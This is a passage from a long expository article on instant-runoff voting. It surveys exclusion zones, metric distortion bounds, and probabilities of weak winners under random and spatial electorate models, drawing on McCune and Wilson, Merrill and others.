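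Tomlinson and colleagues quote Nathan Atkinson and Scott Ganz, who argued in 2022 that IRV favors extreme candidates when the electorate is polarized. The theorem makes that criticism precise, but it applies only when fewer than a third of the voters are in the middle half of the line. Milder polarization still allows center squeezes but doesn't make them inevitable. It is an open question whether the zones still exist when many voters leave candidates unranked.

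### More than one dimension

In *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025), Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg show that the protection disappears when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle or a higher-dimensional box, because the only exclusion zone is then the whole space. This holds for both straight-line distance and city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each issue.

Their proof links a series of elections. If a candidate in an exclusion zone loses, the winner's position must be in the zone too. The center of the rectangle is in every zone, because no position beats it head to head. So they start with an election that a central candidate loses, then find another in which that winner loses, and continue until a candidate in a corner wins. A corner position can't beat any other position head to head, so once the corner is in the zone, every other position must be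 too.

The proof rules out any boundary like the one at 1/6, but it doesn't show that a corner candidate can win a race in which a central candidate is running, because each link is a separate election. On a line, only the nearest rival on each side can take votes from a moderate, whereas in a plane rivals can surround the moderate.

Zones can still exist in less regular electorates. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a long, thin strip of voters with a large triangle of voters at one end and a small one at the other. The large triangle holds about 61 percent of the electorate, and the zone covers most of the shape. Under city-block distance, every voter in the large triangle prefers any candidate in the zone to any candidate at the far end, so the last remaining candidate in the zone always has a majority. This protects the larger camp against the smaller one rather than protecting the center.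 It is unknown whether any connected shape has such a zone under straight-line distance.

The same paper examines 56 friendship networks in schools, assuming that each student votes for the closest candidate in the network. In 33 of them, IRV probably has an approximate zone, one that nearly always holds. But these zones include 95 percent of the students on average, so they exclude few students beyond those at the edge of the network.

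### Comparing total distances

The second set of theorems doesn't require any particular spread of voters. In 2015, Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl introduced metric distortion, which measures how much a voting rule can lose by seeing only rankings. Take any set of ballots and any placement of voters and candidates that would produce them. Divide the winner's total distance from the voters by the lowest total of any candidate. The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take:

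distortion = max [ Σ d(*v*, winner) / min over *c* of Σ d(*v*, *c*) ]

The placements can have any number of dimensions. The distances only have to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

No rule can guarantee a ratio of 1. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. Half of *n* voters prefer *a* to *b* and half prefer *b* to *a*. Suppose the rule elects *a*. The ballots are consistent with *a* at 0, *b* at 1, *a*'s supporters at the midpoint and *b*'s supporters at 1. The total distance is then *n*/4 + *n*/2 = 3*n*/4 for *a* but only *n*/4 for *b*, a ratio of 3. If the rule elects *b*, the mirror image gives the same ratio. Every rule that doesn't use chance therefore has a distortion of at least 3.

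Adding one more voter for *a* breaks the tie and gives *a* an outright majority, yet the ratio is still nearly 3. This is the most severe form of the conflict between majorities and total distance seen in the five-voter example.

A short calculation shows when the ratio can be higher. Suppose a share *p* of the voters prefers the winner to the best candidate, and the two candidates are a distance *D* apart. Those voters are each at least *D*/2 from the best candidate, whose average distance is therefore at least *pD*/2. The other voters are each at most *D* farther from the winner than from the best candidate, which adds at most (1 − *p*)*D* to the winner's average. The ratio is therefore at most

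1 + (1 − *p*)*D* / (*pD*/2) = 2/*p* − 1.

A Condorcet winner has *p* above 1/2, so its total distance from the voters is never more than 3 times the best candidate's. An IRV winner can exceed this limit only if the best candidate was eliminated before the last round and would have beaten the winner head to head.

### How IRV compares with other rules

A plurality winner among *m* candidates has at least 1/*m* of the first-place votes, so the formula gives a limit of 2*m* − 1. Skowron and Elkind, in *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences* (2017), construct plurality and Borda count elections that come arbitrarily close to this limit.

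Their construction can be shown with 100 voters, 34 just to the left of 0 and 66 at 1. If one candidate stands at −1 and two at 1, the 66 voters may split evenly, and plurality elects the candidate at −1 with 34 votes to 33 for each of the others. If instead two candidates stand at −1 and one at 1, the Borda count can elect a candidate at −1 by 134 points to 132, because the 66 voters rank the other candidate at −1 last, which moves the winner up to second on their ballots. In both cases the winner's total distance from the voters is about 166, compared with 34 for a candidate at 1, a ratio of nearly 5. IRV elects a candidate at 1 in both races.

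| Rule | Distortion with *m* candidates |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2*m* − 1 |
| Borda count | 2*m* − 1 |
| IRV, any space | between order √log *m* and order log *m* |
| IRV, doubling dimension *d* | at most order *d* log log *m* |
| IRV, on a line | at most 15 |
| Copeland rule | 5 |
| Best rule without chance | 3 |

The Copeland rule elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule with a distortion of 3. Rules that draw the winner by a weighted lottery can have a lower distortion on average. Cai, Frank and colleagues prove in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) that the best of these rules has a distortion between 2.11264 and 2.1248.

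### Three candidates

With three candidates, IRV's distortion is exactly 3, and no rule that avoids chance has a lower one. If the best candidate, E, reaches the last round, then the winner, W, has beaten E head to head, and W's total distance from the voters is at most three times E's. Suppose instead that E goes out first and W beats F in the last round. For each voter, subtract the distance to W from three times the distance to E. If the sum of these numbers is never negative, the same limit holds. Let *D* be the distance from E to W. The triangle inequality gives the lowest possible number for each kind of voter, which depends on where F stands.

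| Voter's ranking | If F is at the same point as E | If F is *D* away from E |
|---|---|---|
| W first | *D* | *D* |
| E first, W second | *D* | −*D* |
| E first, F second | −*D* | −*D* |
| F first | −*D* | 0 |

When F is at the same point as E, the voters who contribute *D* are W's supporters in the last round. They are a majority, so the sum can't be negative. When F is *D* away from E, W's first-place voters contribute *D* each and E's contribute −*D* each. W had at least as many first places as E, so the sum again can't be negative. For positions in between, each entry changes in proportion to F's distance from E, so the sum still can't be negative. Moving F farther away can only increase the sum.

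A three-candidate center squeeze can therefore elect a candidate even though a large majority prefers the eliminated centrist, but the ratio of distances can't exceed the maximum possible in a two-candidate majority vote.

### Larger fields

Skowron and Elkind proved both of the general limits for IRV. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, give a simpler proof of the upper limit. Suppose more than half the voters are within a short distance *r* of the best candidate. When *k* candidates remain, the one eliminated has at most 1/*k* of the votes, so at most that share of ballots moves. Each time one of these nearby voters' ballots moves, it goes to a candidate at most 2*r* farther from the best candidate than the previous one. Over the whole count, the average drift is at most 4*r* times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, a sum that grows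 like log *m*. A candidate much farther away could not get these voters' support, and so could not win a majority. If the winner is that far away, then, at least half the voters must be more than *r* from the best candidate, which makes the best candidate's total distance from the voters large too.

The constants matter in ordinary elections. This proof limits IRV's distortion to 8(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) + 5, which is about 28 for ten candidates, while plurality's distortion for ten candidates is 19. The limit is lower than plurality's distortion only when there are at least 17 candidates. IRV may well do better than plurality with five or ten candidates, as it does with three, but this limit doesn't prove that.

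The lower limit is even more remote from real elections. Skowron and Elkind arrange candidates in a tree and connect the best candidate to the tip of every branch. Most voters are at or near the tips. Nobody ranks the best candidate first, so that candidate is eliminated immediately. The count then eliminates the tips, then the layer above them, and so on until the root wins. With each layer eliminated, votes move one step farther from the best candidate. Every extra layer needs about twice as many branches per node as the one before. By direct count, the ratio first passes 3 with eight layers, which takes almost 90 billion candidates. The construction proves that no constant limits IRV's ratio in every space, but it isn't evidence that the ratio gets large with ten candidates.

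It also needs a space with very many dimensions. Anagnostides and colleagues measure the number of dimensions with the doubling dimension *d*, defined so that any ball can be covered by 2^*d* balls of half its radius. For ordinary space, *d* is proportional to the usual number of dimensions. They prove that the distortion is at most of order *d* log log *m*, which barely grows with the number of candidates *m*, and they suspect the true limit is of order *d* alone. They also construct cases in which the distortion is of order √*d*.

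On a line, they prove a limit of 15 and say they did not try to find the lowest possible one. Suppose again that most voters live near the best candidate. When the last candidate near them is eliminated, their votes can go only to the nearest remaining candidate on the left or the nearest on the right. In the main case, one of those two then has at least a quarter of all votes. A distant candidate can win only if it and another distant candidate both outlast this neighbor, so each needs at least a quarter of the votes. Together they need at least half, but less than half the electorate is available to them.

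Nobody appears to have narrowed the gap between the general limits since 2017. *Instant Runoff Voting on Graphs* (Birmpas, Chionas and colleagues, 2026) still cites them as √log *m* and log *m*, and proves the same limits for networks in which every node is a voter and distance is the number of links.

If the voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the exclusion zone gives a much tighter limit. A candidate at position *x* is on average (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)/2 from the voters, which is 1/4 at the center and 13/36 at the edge of the zone. The IRV winner is either in the zone or the candidate closest to the center, so the ratio can't exceed 13/9, or about 1.44. Under plurality, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2.

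### What a worst case leaves open

Distortion describes the worst possible election, however rare, so a rule with high distortion, such as the Borda count, can still do well on average in simulated electorates. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) assumes that voters rank candidates with some randomness instead of strictly by distance. With enough randomness and a very large electorate, Borda's distortion no longer grows with the number of candidates, because adding candidates close to a bad one raises the bad candidate's score less reliably.

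The ratio also doesn't show whether the winner was the worst candidate available. In the earlier five-voter example, L was the minimum-utility candidate, yet the ratio was only 1.14. In the two-candidate example, adding a third candidate far from everyone leaves the ratio at 3, but *a* is no longer the worst candidate.

Whether IRV can elect the minimum-utility candidate depends more on symmetry than on distortion. When voters are symmetric about the center of a line, the candidate closer to the center wins any head-to-head contest and has the smaller total distance from the voters. The minimum-utility candidate is then the Condorcet loser, whom IRV never elects. An IRV winner can have the largest total distance from the voters only if the electorate is lopsided or has more than one dimension.

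Whether IRV or plurality has the better worst case also depends on what is measured. In *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, Pierczynski and Skowron (2019) measure how far the share of voters who find the winner acceptable can fall below the share for the most widely accepted candidate. Under IRV with *m* candidates, the shortfall can reach 1 − 1/2^(*m*−1), which is worse than under plurality. With three candidates, it is 75 percentage points. The original center squeeze comes close to this if all the voters accept E but only W's own supporters, 26 percent of the voters, accept W.

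## How likely it is when rankings are random

The proofs establish which weak candidates IRV can elect, but not how often it elects them. The simplest way to get a frequency is to assume that voters rank three candidates at random. Voting theorists use two main models of random voting, both of which assume that every voter ranks all the candidates. Under impartial culture, each voter independently picks one of the six possible rankings with equal probability. Under impartial anonymous culture, every possible profile, or set of totals for the six rankings, is equally likely. *Condorcet's paradox and anonymous preference profiles* (Gehrlein and Fishburn, 1976) introduced the anonymous model.

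### Two kinds of randomness

An election with three voters and three candidates shows how impartial culture and anonymous culture differ. The voters can fill in their ballots in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, which produce 56 different profiles. Under anonymous culture, each profile has a probability of 1/56. Under impartial culture, a profile is more likely if the voters can produce it in more ways. One of the 216 ways gives all three votes to A-B-C, while six ways give one vote each to A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Those three ballots form a cycle, and so do their reverses. The probability of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 5.6 percent, under impartial culture and 2/56, or 3.6 percent, under anonymous culture.

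In large electorates, impartial culture produces near-ties almost every time, because the voters' independent choices average out. With a million voters, a candidate's number of first places typically differs from 333,333 by only about 470. In 19 elections out of 20, the head-to-head margin between two given candidates is below 0.2 percent of the vote. Results vary far more under anonymous culture, where a candidate's share of first places typically differs from one-third by about 18 percentage points, and some candidate has a first-round majority in 9/16 of elections.

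Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, describe both models with an urn that holds six balls, each a different color representing one ranking. Under impartial culture, each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking and puts it back. In anonymous culture, the voter also adds another ball of the same color. Later voters then tend to follow earlier ones, so some rankings become much more common than others.

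### The event as a set of inequalities

A is the candidate with the most first-place votes, B has the second most and C has the fewest. The notation for the six ballot counts is as follows.

| Ranking | A-B-C | A-C-B | B-A-C | B-C-A | C-A-B | C-B-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *c*₁ | *c*₂ |

The labeling means that *a*₁ + *a*₂ > *b*₁ + *b*₂ > *c*₁ + *c*₂. The Borda scores are:

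- A: 2*a*₁ + 2*a*₂ + *b*₁ + *c*₁
- B: 2*b*₁ + 2*b*₂ + *a*₁ + *c*₂
- C: 2*c*₁ + 2*c*₂ + *a*₂ + *b*₂

IRV elects A if *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *c*₁ > *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *c*₂, and B if the inequality is reversed. So IRV elects the Borda loser in two cases, when A wins with the lowest Borda score and when B does. The 19-voter example is the second case, because its winner had the second-most first-place votes.

The last-place totals are *b*₂ + *c*₂ for A, *a*₂ + *c*₁ for B and *a*₁ + *b*₁ for C, and the winner's total must be the highest. The same inequalities identify the Bucklin loser, as long as A has no majority of first places.

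### Anonymous culture and volumes

Dividing the six counts by the number of voters gives six shares that add up to 1. Each profile is then a point in a five-dimensional solid, and each inequality slices off part of the solid with a flat cut. Since all profiles are equally likely, the probability of an event in a very large electorate is the fraction of the volume that remains after the cuts.

For a finite electorate, an Ehrhart polynomial gives the number of profiles in such a region, or a few of them do, alternating as the number of voters changes. *On Ehrhart polynomials and probability calculations in voting theory* (Lepelley, Louichi and Smaoui, 2008) credits the mathematician Eugène Ehrhart with the theory behind counting methods that other voting theorists had proposed.

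Cycles make a simple example. In all, *V* voters can produce

(*V* + 1)(*V* + 2)(*V* + 3)(*V* + 4)(*V* + 5) / 120

profiles. When *V* is odd, a formula of Gehrlein and Fishburn's implies that the number of cyclic ones is

(*V* − 1)(*V* + 1)(*V* + 3)(*V* + 5)(*V* + 7) / 1920.

For three voters, these formulas give 56 and 2, as above. As *V* grows, only the leading terms matter, and the ratio approaches 120/1920, or 1/16, which is the fraction of the solid's volume where there is no Condorcet winner.

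The polynomials for the Borda loser are much more complicated, so McCune and Wilson used a program called Normaliz, which gave a limiting probability of 4301/241920, or 1.78 percent.

### Impartial culture and areas on a sphere

Under impartial culture, nearly every profile in a large electorate is very close to the point at which each ranking has a sixth of the votes, so volumes can't be used to calculate probabilities. The profile still differs from that point by chance, and every direction is equally likely. Each inequality above compares two quantities that are equal at that point, so whether it holds depends on the direction of the difference, not its size. If each direction is a point on a sphere, the probability of an event is the fraction of the sphere's surface on which all the event's inequalities hold. Saari and Tataru (1999) developed this approach from a technique of the geometer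 Ludwig Schläfli.

McCune and Wilson begin with the probability that the first places come out in the order A, B, C and that B then overtakes A in the final round. That requires three inequalities:

- *a*₁ + *a*₂ − *b*₁ − *b*₂ > 0
- *b*₁ + *b*₂ − *c*₁ − *c*₂ > 0
- −*a*₁ − *a*₂ + *b*₁ + *b*₂ − *c*₁ + *c*₂ > 0

Together the inequalities mark out a triangle on an ordinary sphere. If **v** and **w** are the lists of coefficients in two of the inequalities, the cosine of the angle between the corresponding sides is −**v**·**w** / (‖**v**‖ ‖**w**‖). For the top two inequalities, **v**·**w** is −2 and ‖**v**‖ and ‖**w**‖ are both 2, so the cosine is 1/2 and the angle is 60°. The other two angles are 35.3° and 114.1°.

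The angles of a triangle on a sphere add up to more than 180°, and the excess is proportional to the triangle's area. The whole sphere corresponds to 720°. The angles here add up to 209.4°, so the probability is

(209.4 − 180) / 720 = 0.0408.

The candidates can finish the first round in six equally likely orders, so the first-round runner-up wins about 24.5 percent of elections (6 × 0.0408).

Each Borda condition adds a dimension to the sphere, and McCune and Wilson then have to evaluate integrals numerically. Requiring A to have a higher Borda score than B cuts the probability from 0.0408 to 0.0134. In most of those cases, with a probability of 0.0113, B still has a higher score than C. That leaves 0.00213 for the case in which B wins and is the Borda loser. A similar calculation gives 0.00256 for the case in which A wins and is the Borda loser. Adding the two cases and multiplying by the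 six possible orders gives

6 × (0.00213 + 0.00256) = 0.0281, or 2.81 percent.

### The results

The table compares McCune and Wilson's results for IRV with the rates for plurality, which come from leaving the final round out of the inequalities. *On the Likelihood of the Borda Effect* (Kamwa, 2019) gives the rates at which plurality elects a Condorcet loser.

| Winner is the | IRV, anonymous | Plurality, anonymous | IRV, impartial | Plurality, impartial |
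|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda loser | 1.78% | 2.41% | 2.81% | 4.45% |
| Bucklin loser | 4.99% | 7.87% | 7.18% | 16.40% |
| Candidate with the most last places | 6.38% | 9.26% | 7.18% | 16.40% |
| Condorcet loser | 0 | 2.78% | 0 | 3.38% |

Under anonymous culture, IRV elects the Bucklin loser with probability 115/2304 and the candidate with the most last places with probability 49/768. The difference, 1/72, is the probability that a candidate has both a first-round majority and the most last places. Such a candidate wins under IRV but is not the Bucklin loser. About one majority winner in 40 has the most last places. Under impartial culture, the two probabilities are equal because a large electorate almost never produces a majority winner. With a million voters, a candidate would need about 167,000 more first places than expected to win a majority.

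Majority winners, who are never Borda or Bucklin losers, also account for anonymous culture's lower rates. In the 7/16 of elections without a majority winner, IRV elects the Borda loser 4.1 percent of the time and the Bucklin loser 11.4 percent. Both rates are higher than in elections without a majority winner under impartial culture, although McCune and Wilson call impartial culture a "worst-case" environment because its elections are so close.

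### Comparison with other ways of choosing

A winner chosen at random would come last on each of these measures a third of the time. IRV winners do so between about one-nineteenth and one-fifth as often. Any sensible rule should beat a lottery, but IRV also does better than plurality in every row of the table.

IRV's final round prevents more wins by the Borda loser than it causes. Under impartial culture, plurality elects the Borda loser in 4.45 percent of elections. That candidate also wins IRV's final round in only 1.54 percent of all elections, so the final round prevents about two-thirds of these wins. In another 1.28 percent of elections, it replaces a plurality winner who is not the Borda loser with a runner-up who is.

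Other positional rules vary widely in how often they elect a Condorcet loser. Kamwa finds that antiplurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, does so in 2.95 percent of elections under anonymous culture and 3.38 percent under impartial culture. The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser. According to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, a rule that gives 1 point for a first place and about 0.372 for a second elects one in 0.13 percent of elections under anonymous culture. Gehrlein and Lepelley report slightly higher rates for plurality, 2.96 and 3.71 percent, because they count only elections that have a Condorcet winner.

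Kamwa also calculates how often the winner would lose head to head to at least one rival. For plurality, this happens in 20.1 percent of elections under anonymous culture and 34.3 percent under impartial culture. For IRV, the figures are 9.2 and 12.2 percent. Most of the IRV cases are cycles, which make up 6.25 percent of elections under anonymous culture and 8.77 percent under impartial culture. The other cases, about 3 percent of elections, have a Condorcet winner who loses under IRV.

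IRV elects a Borda loser only when a majority would have preferred another candidate to the winner. Even in those elections, the winner has the lowest Borda score only about a fifth of the time.

### What random electorates can show

These probabilities are a baseline for elections without ideology. In both models, no candidate has a built-in advantage and no two candidates are designed to be alike, so weak winners result only from the counting rule and chance. The models also allow a fair comparison of rules, because each rule is applied to the same electorates and anyone can check the results exactly.

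These models don't forecast real elections. Gehrlein and Lepelley call it "extraordinarily unsurprising" that empirical studies find real preferences don't fit either model, and say nobody claimed they did. They defend the models by arguing that near-ties exaggerate the paradoxes that involve head-to-head contests, so a paradox that is rare in the models should be even rarer in practice. The argument holds up well for cycles. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) contrasts their 6.25 percent rate under anonymous culture with a rate of essentially zero in real elections.

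The argument is less convincing for weak winners. Gehrlein and Lepelley themselves showed, in *On the probability of observing Borda's paradox* (2010), that a Condorcet loser can become more likely to win as voters' preferences become more coherent. When voters and candidates are arranged on a left-right line, IRV can't elect the Bucklin loser but can still elect the Borda loser. How often it does so depends on where the voters and candidates stand, so 2.81 percent is not an upper limit.

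The rates also don't measure how weak the winner is. In an impartial-culture election with a million voters, the average Borda score is a million points, and the Borda loser typically scores only about 850 points less, a gap of less than 0.1 percent. Electing that candidate would technically be a failure, but few voters would notice. In the center squeeze with 100 voters, W's score was 23 percent below the average.

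## Simulated electorates with ideological positions

The impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture models don't give voters or candidates ideological positions, so they can't show whether ideology makes weak winners more common. McCune and Wilson study this using spatial models, which place voters and candidates on an ideological spectrum. These models also let them count how often the minimum-utility candidate wins.

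### How the simulations work

Each simulated election had 4,001 voters and three candidates, with positions drawn at random from the same distribution. McCune and Wilson ran 100,000 elections for each model and recorded how often the IRV winner came last on each measure. Electorates of 1,001 and 3,001 voters gave essentially the same results.

The simulations used three distributions of voters. The first is a single cluster shaped like a standard bell curve. The second has two equal clusters centered at −1 and 1. The third has the same two centers but puts 60 percent of the voters on the left and 40 percent on the right. The standard deviation of each cluster ranges from 0.25 to 0.70 and determines how polarized the electorate is. The figures below are for a standard deviation of 0.5, at which only 6 percent of voters in the distribution with two equal clusters are within a quarter of a unit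 of the center.

McCune and Wilson drew the two coordinates separately for elections in a plane, so two clusters on each axis produce four groups of voters at the corners of a square.

Every model was run once with complete ballots and once with each voter having a 35 percent chance of casting a bullet vote, regardless of ideological position. Thirty-five percent was the median rate of bullet voting in the American elections described earlier.

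| Electorate | Borda loser wins, complete ballots | Minimum-utility candidate wins, complete ballots | Borda loser wins, with bullet votes | Minimum-utility candidate wins, with bullet votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster on a line | 1.74% | 0.19% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Two equal clusters on a line | 8.86% | 0.69% | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| 60/40 clusters on a line | 1.68% | 3.68% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| One cluster in a plane | 0.33% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
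| One cluster on one axis, two equal on the other | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Two equal clusters on both axes | 12.08% | 2.70% | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| 60/40 clusters on both axes | 0.40% | 3.59% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The Borda figures with bullet votes use average scoring. Optimistic and pessimistic scoring give similar rates.

Borda losers do not win more often just because voters have ideological positions. With one cluster of voters on a line, their win rate is almost the same as the 1.78 percent under anonymous culture, and with one cluster in a plane it is much lower. Polarization raises the rate sharply, but only when the camps are balanced. The rate falls from 8.86 percent with a 50/50 split to 1.68 percent with a 60/40 split.

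In these simulations, instant-runoff voting never elects the Bucklin loser when voters and candidates are placed on a line. When they are placed in a plane and ballots are complete, the highest rate in McCune and Wilson's sample of models is 3.18 percent of elections, in the model with two clusters on one axis only. The candidate with the most last-place rankings wins most often in the model with two equal clusters on both axes, in 8.53 percent of elections.

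### Why balanced camps elect Borda losers

When three candidates are drawn from two equal clusters, two come from one cluster and one from the other about three times in four. McCune and Wilson examined many simulated elections and found that a Borda loser typically wins when the more moderate of the two candidates from the same cluster is the Condorcet winner but has the fewest first-place votes. This is a center squeeze, although the squeezed candidate may be well inside one of the clusters.

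Suppose B is at −1.2, C at 0.8 and A at 1.1. In an electorate with two equal clusters, 1,000 typical voters would rank them as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | B | C | A |
| 270 | A | C | B |
| 235 | C | A | B |
| 18 | C | B | A |

In head-to-head contests, C beats B by 523 votes to 477 and A by 730 to 270. But C has only 253 first-choice votes, so instant-runoff voting eliminates C, and A then beats B by 505 to 495.

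| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 270 | 477 | 253 |
| Borda score | 775 | 972 | 1,253 |
| Average distance from the voters | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.12 |

A is the Borda loser because it splits the right's first-place rankings with C and is ranked last on every ballot from the left. B gets all of the left's first-place rankings, which alone are worth nearly one point per voter. But B is the minimum-utility candidate because it is farthest from the center.

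The two kinds of weak candidate must be different people here, because IRV can't elect the candidate with the lowest utility when positions lie on a line, the electorate is perfectly symmetric, and all ballots are complete.

The small rates in the table, 0.19 and 0.69 percent, arise because a random sample of 4,001 voters is never perfectly balanced. If the left happens to have slightly more voters, B can beat A even though B is slightly farther from the center. In one such example from McCune and Wilson, the winner has the lowest social utility but a slightly higher Borda score than the other finalist.

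McCune and Wilson consider the worst outcome to be electing a Borda loser who also has the lowest utility. They calculated that, with complete ballots, IRV elects such a candidate at a substantial rate only when the electorate has equal, highly polarized clusters.

### What bullet votes change

Now suppose 35 percent of each group in the example cast bullet votes. When IRV eliminates C, A gains 153 votes instead of 235, and B gains 12 instead of 18. B wins 489 to 423.

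The winner is now the minimum-utility candidate instead of the Borda loser, although no voter's opinion has changed. The same shift explains much of the table. In a balanced, polarized electorate, the lone candidate on one side starts with nearly half the votes, while the two on the other side depend on transfers from each other. If a third of those transfers disappear, the lone candidate usually wins, even if they are far from the center. As a result, minimum-utility candidates win more often and Borda losers win less often.

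Borda losers still win occasionally. McCune and Wilson found that, for average Borda, this seems to require two candidates very close together near the middle of one camp and a third on the other side, even farther from the center. They say they don't know why these exact conditions matter.

Some arithmetic partly explains this. Suppose A and C divide the vote on their side almost evenly, with C just behind, all of C's voters prefer A to B, and all of B's voters prefer C to A. If 35 percent of each group cast bullet votes, A can win only if B has less than about 45 percent of the first places, and A has a lower average Borda score than B only if B has more than about 40 percent. For both to happen, with two equal clusters on a line, B must be between 0.7 and 1.1 units farther from the center than C. With complete ballots, B's share can be anywhere from 43 to 50 percent, and the difference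 in distance anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Candidates drawn from clusters with a standard deviation of 0.5 fall in the 0 to 0.9 range much more often than in the 0.7 to 1.1 range.

### Unequal camps and two dimensions

In the 60/40 electorate, the minimum-utility candidate wins 3.7 percent of the time with or without bullet votes. This is probably because many of these winners have a majority of first-place votes, so no votes are transferred.

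For example, if one candidate stands at −1.7 and the others at 0.9 and 1.1, the candidate at −1.7 is nearest to 53 percent of the voters but farthest from the voters on average, at 1.52 units compared with 1.30 and 1.42 for the others. As in the five-voter example, plurality, IRV and every Condorcet rule would elect the same candidate, here the one at −1.7, so the result is not specific to IRV.

In the 60/40 electorate, by contrast, McCune and Wilson found that when a Borda loser wins, two candidates are usually in the larger camp and the third is slightly right of center, between 0 and 0.5. The outer candidate in the larger camp wins after the adjacent Condorcet winner is eliminated. The third candidate needs support from voters near the center to have a higher Borda score than the winner.

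A highly polarized electorate has almost no such voters. McCune and Wilson say this partly explains why Borda losers win more often in the 60/40 electorate as the clusters spread out, although they win less often in the balanced one. They say they cannot give definitive answers.

In a plane, a candidate can be closer to the center than a rival and still have a larger total distance from the voters. If each of the four groups were a single point, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1), a candidate at (1, 1) would be on average 1.71 units from the voters. A second candidate at (1.41, 0) would be the same distance from the center but between two groups, and would average 1.85 units. If the second candidate moved slightly inward and each group spread out a little, the second candidate would narrowly beat the first head to head while still being farther from the voters overall.

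McCune and Wilson show an election in which IRV eliminates the most central candidate first. The winner is closer to the center than the other finalist but is both the Borda loser and the minimum-utility candidate.

The 21.2 percent rate for minimum-utility winners with bullet votes is the highest in the sample, though still below the one-third expected from a lottery. McCune and Wilson do not explain this figure in detail, but near-ties probably contribute. When candidates stand in different corners of a balanced square, their head-to-head contests are close and their total distances from the voters are similar. Losing a third of the transfers can then easily change the winner, but the minimum-utility candidate may be only slightly farther from the voters than the others.

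### Plurality and Condorcet rules in the same electorates

McCune and Wilson also compared IRV with plurality and minimax, a Condorcet rule, in two-dimensional electorates with equal clusters on at least one axis. When no candidate wins every head-to-head contest, minimax elects the one whose worst loss is smallest. The choice of Condorcet rule hardly mattered, because more than 99 percent of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner.

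Plurality was much more likely than IRV to elect the minimum-utility candidate. In the example on a line, plurality would elect B, who has 477 first-place votes but loses to both rivals head to head and is the farthest from the voters. With complete ballots, the Condorcet rule was usually only slightly better than IRV at avoiding the minimum-utility candidate, but it was substantially better in highly polarized electorates.

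With bullet votes, the Condorcet rule and IRV elected the minimum-utility candidate about equally often. The Condorcet rule can count only the preferences that voters mark on their ballots, so bullet votes can change the winner. In the example, after 35 percent of each group have cast bullet votes, B beats A by 489 to 423 and C by 477 to 429. B is the Condorcet winner on these ballots, although C would still win both of its contests if everyone's preferences were known.

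The Condorcet rule elected Borda losers far less often than IRV did. It can never elect one when ballots are complete and there is a Condorcet winner. It also did better than IRV on optimistic Borda with bullet votes, where there is no such guarantee.

Plurality did surprisingly well on this measure in polarized electorates. McCune and Wilson attribute this to plurality's tendency to elect the lone candidate in one camp, who gets enough first-place votes to avoid having the lowest Borda score. The lone candidate is often the one farthest from the voters, which is a good reason not to judge a rule only by how often it elects Borda losers.

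### How good the average winner is

A rule can avoid the worst candidate and still regularly miss the best. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, estimated how often seven voting systems elect the Condorcet winner and how much social utility their winners provide. The second measure, social-utility efficiency, compares a rule's winners with the best candidates and with candidates chosen at random:

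efficiency = (winner's average utility − random candidate's average utility) / (best candidate's average utility − random candidate's average utility)

A rule that always elects the best candidate scores 100 percent, and a lottery scores 0. A rule that does worse than a lottery has a negative score.

Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems*, which favors Condorcet methods, reprints figures from simulations with five candidates and 1,000 voters in Merrill's *Making Multicandidate Elections More Democratic* (1988). In the spatial electorates, voters' opinions follow a bell-shaped distribution on two or four issues, with or without correlation between the issues. The ranges below cover those four combinations. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

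| Rule | Random rankings | Candidates as spread out as voters | Candidates half as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70 | 64–93 | −1 to 52 |
| IRV | 82 | 88–98 | 40–82 |
| Coombs | 87 | 96–98 | 92–94 |
| Black | 93 | 97–99 | 96–98 |
| Borda count | 95 | 98–99 | 96–99 |

IRV's winners provide most of the possible utility when candidates are as spread out as voters, but much less when candidates are more moderate than voters. The results for Black's rule and the Borda count hardly change. IRV's rate of electing Condorcet winners also falls, from 78–97 percent to 34–72 percent. When candidates crowd into the middle, the moderates among them get few first-choice votes, while the candidates on the edges get the first-choice votes of all the voters beyond them.

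The low efficiency figures exaggerate how much voters lose, because moderate candidates differ less from one another. If voters' positions on a line follow a standard normal distribution, with the center at 0, a candidate at 1 is on average 0.37 units farther from voters than a candidate at the center, while a candidate at 0.5 is only 0.10 units farther. An election that achieves only 40 percent of the possible improvement may therefore leave voters only slightly worse off than the best result would have.

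Merrill's efficiency figures do not show how often a rule elects the worst candidate, but a 1978 study by Chamberlin and Cohen, which Accurate Democracy also reprints, comes closer. The table covers simulated elections with four candidates, four issues and 1,000 voters, in which the candidates' positions were only 0.4 times as spread out as the voters'. It shows how often each rule elected the candidate nearest the center, the next nearest and so on.

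| Rule | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 87% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Borda count | 81% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
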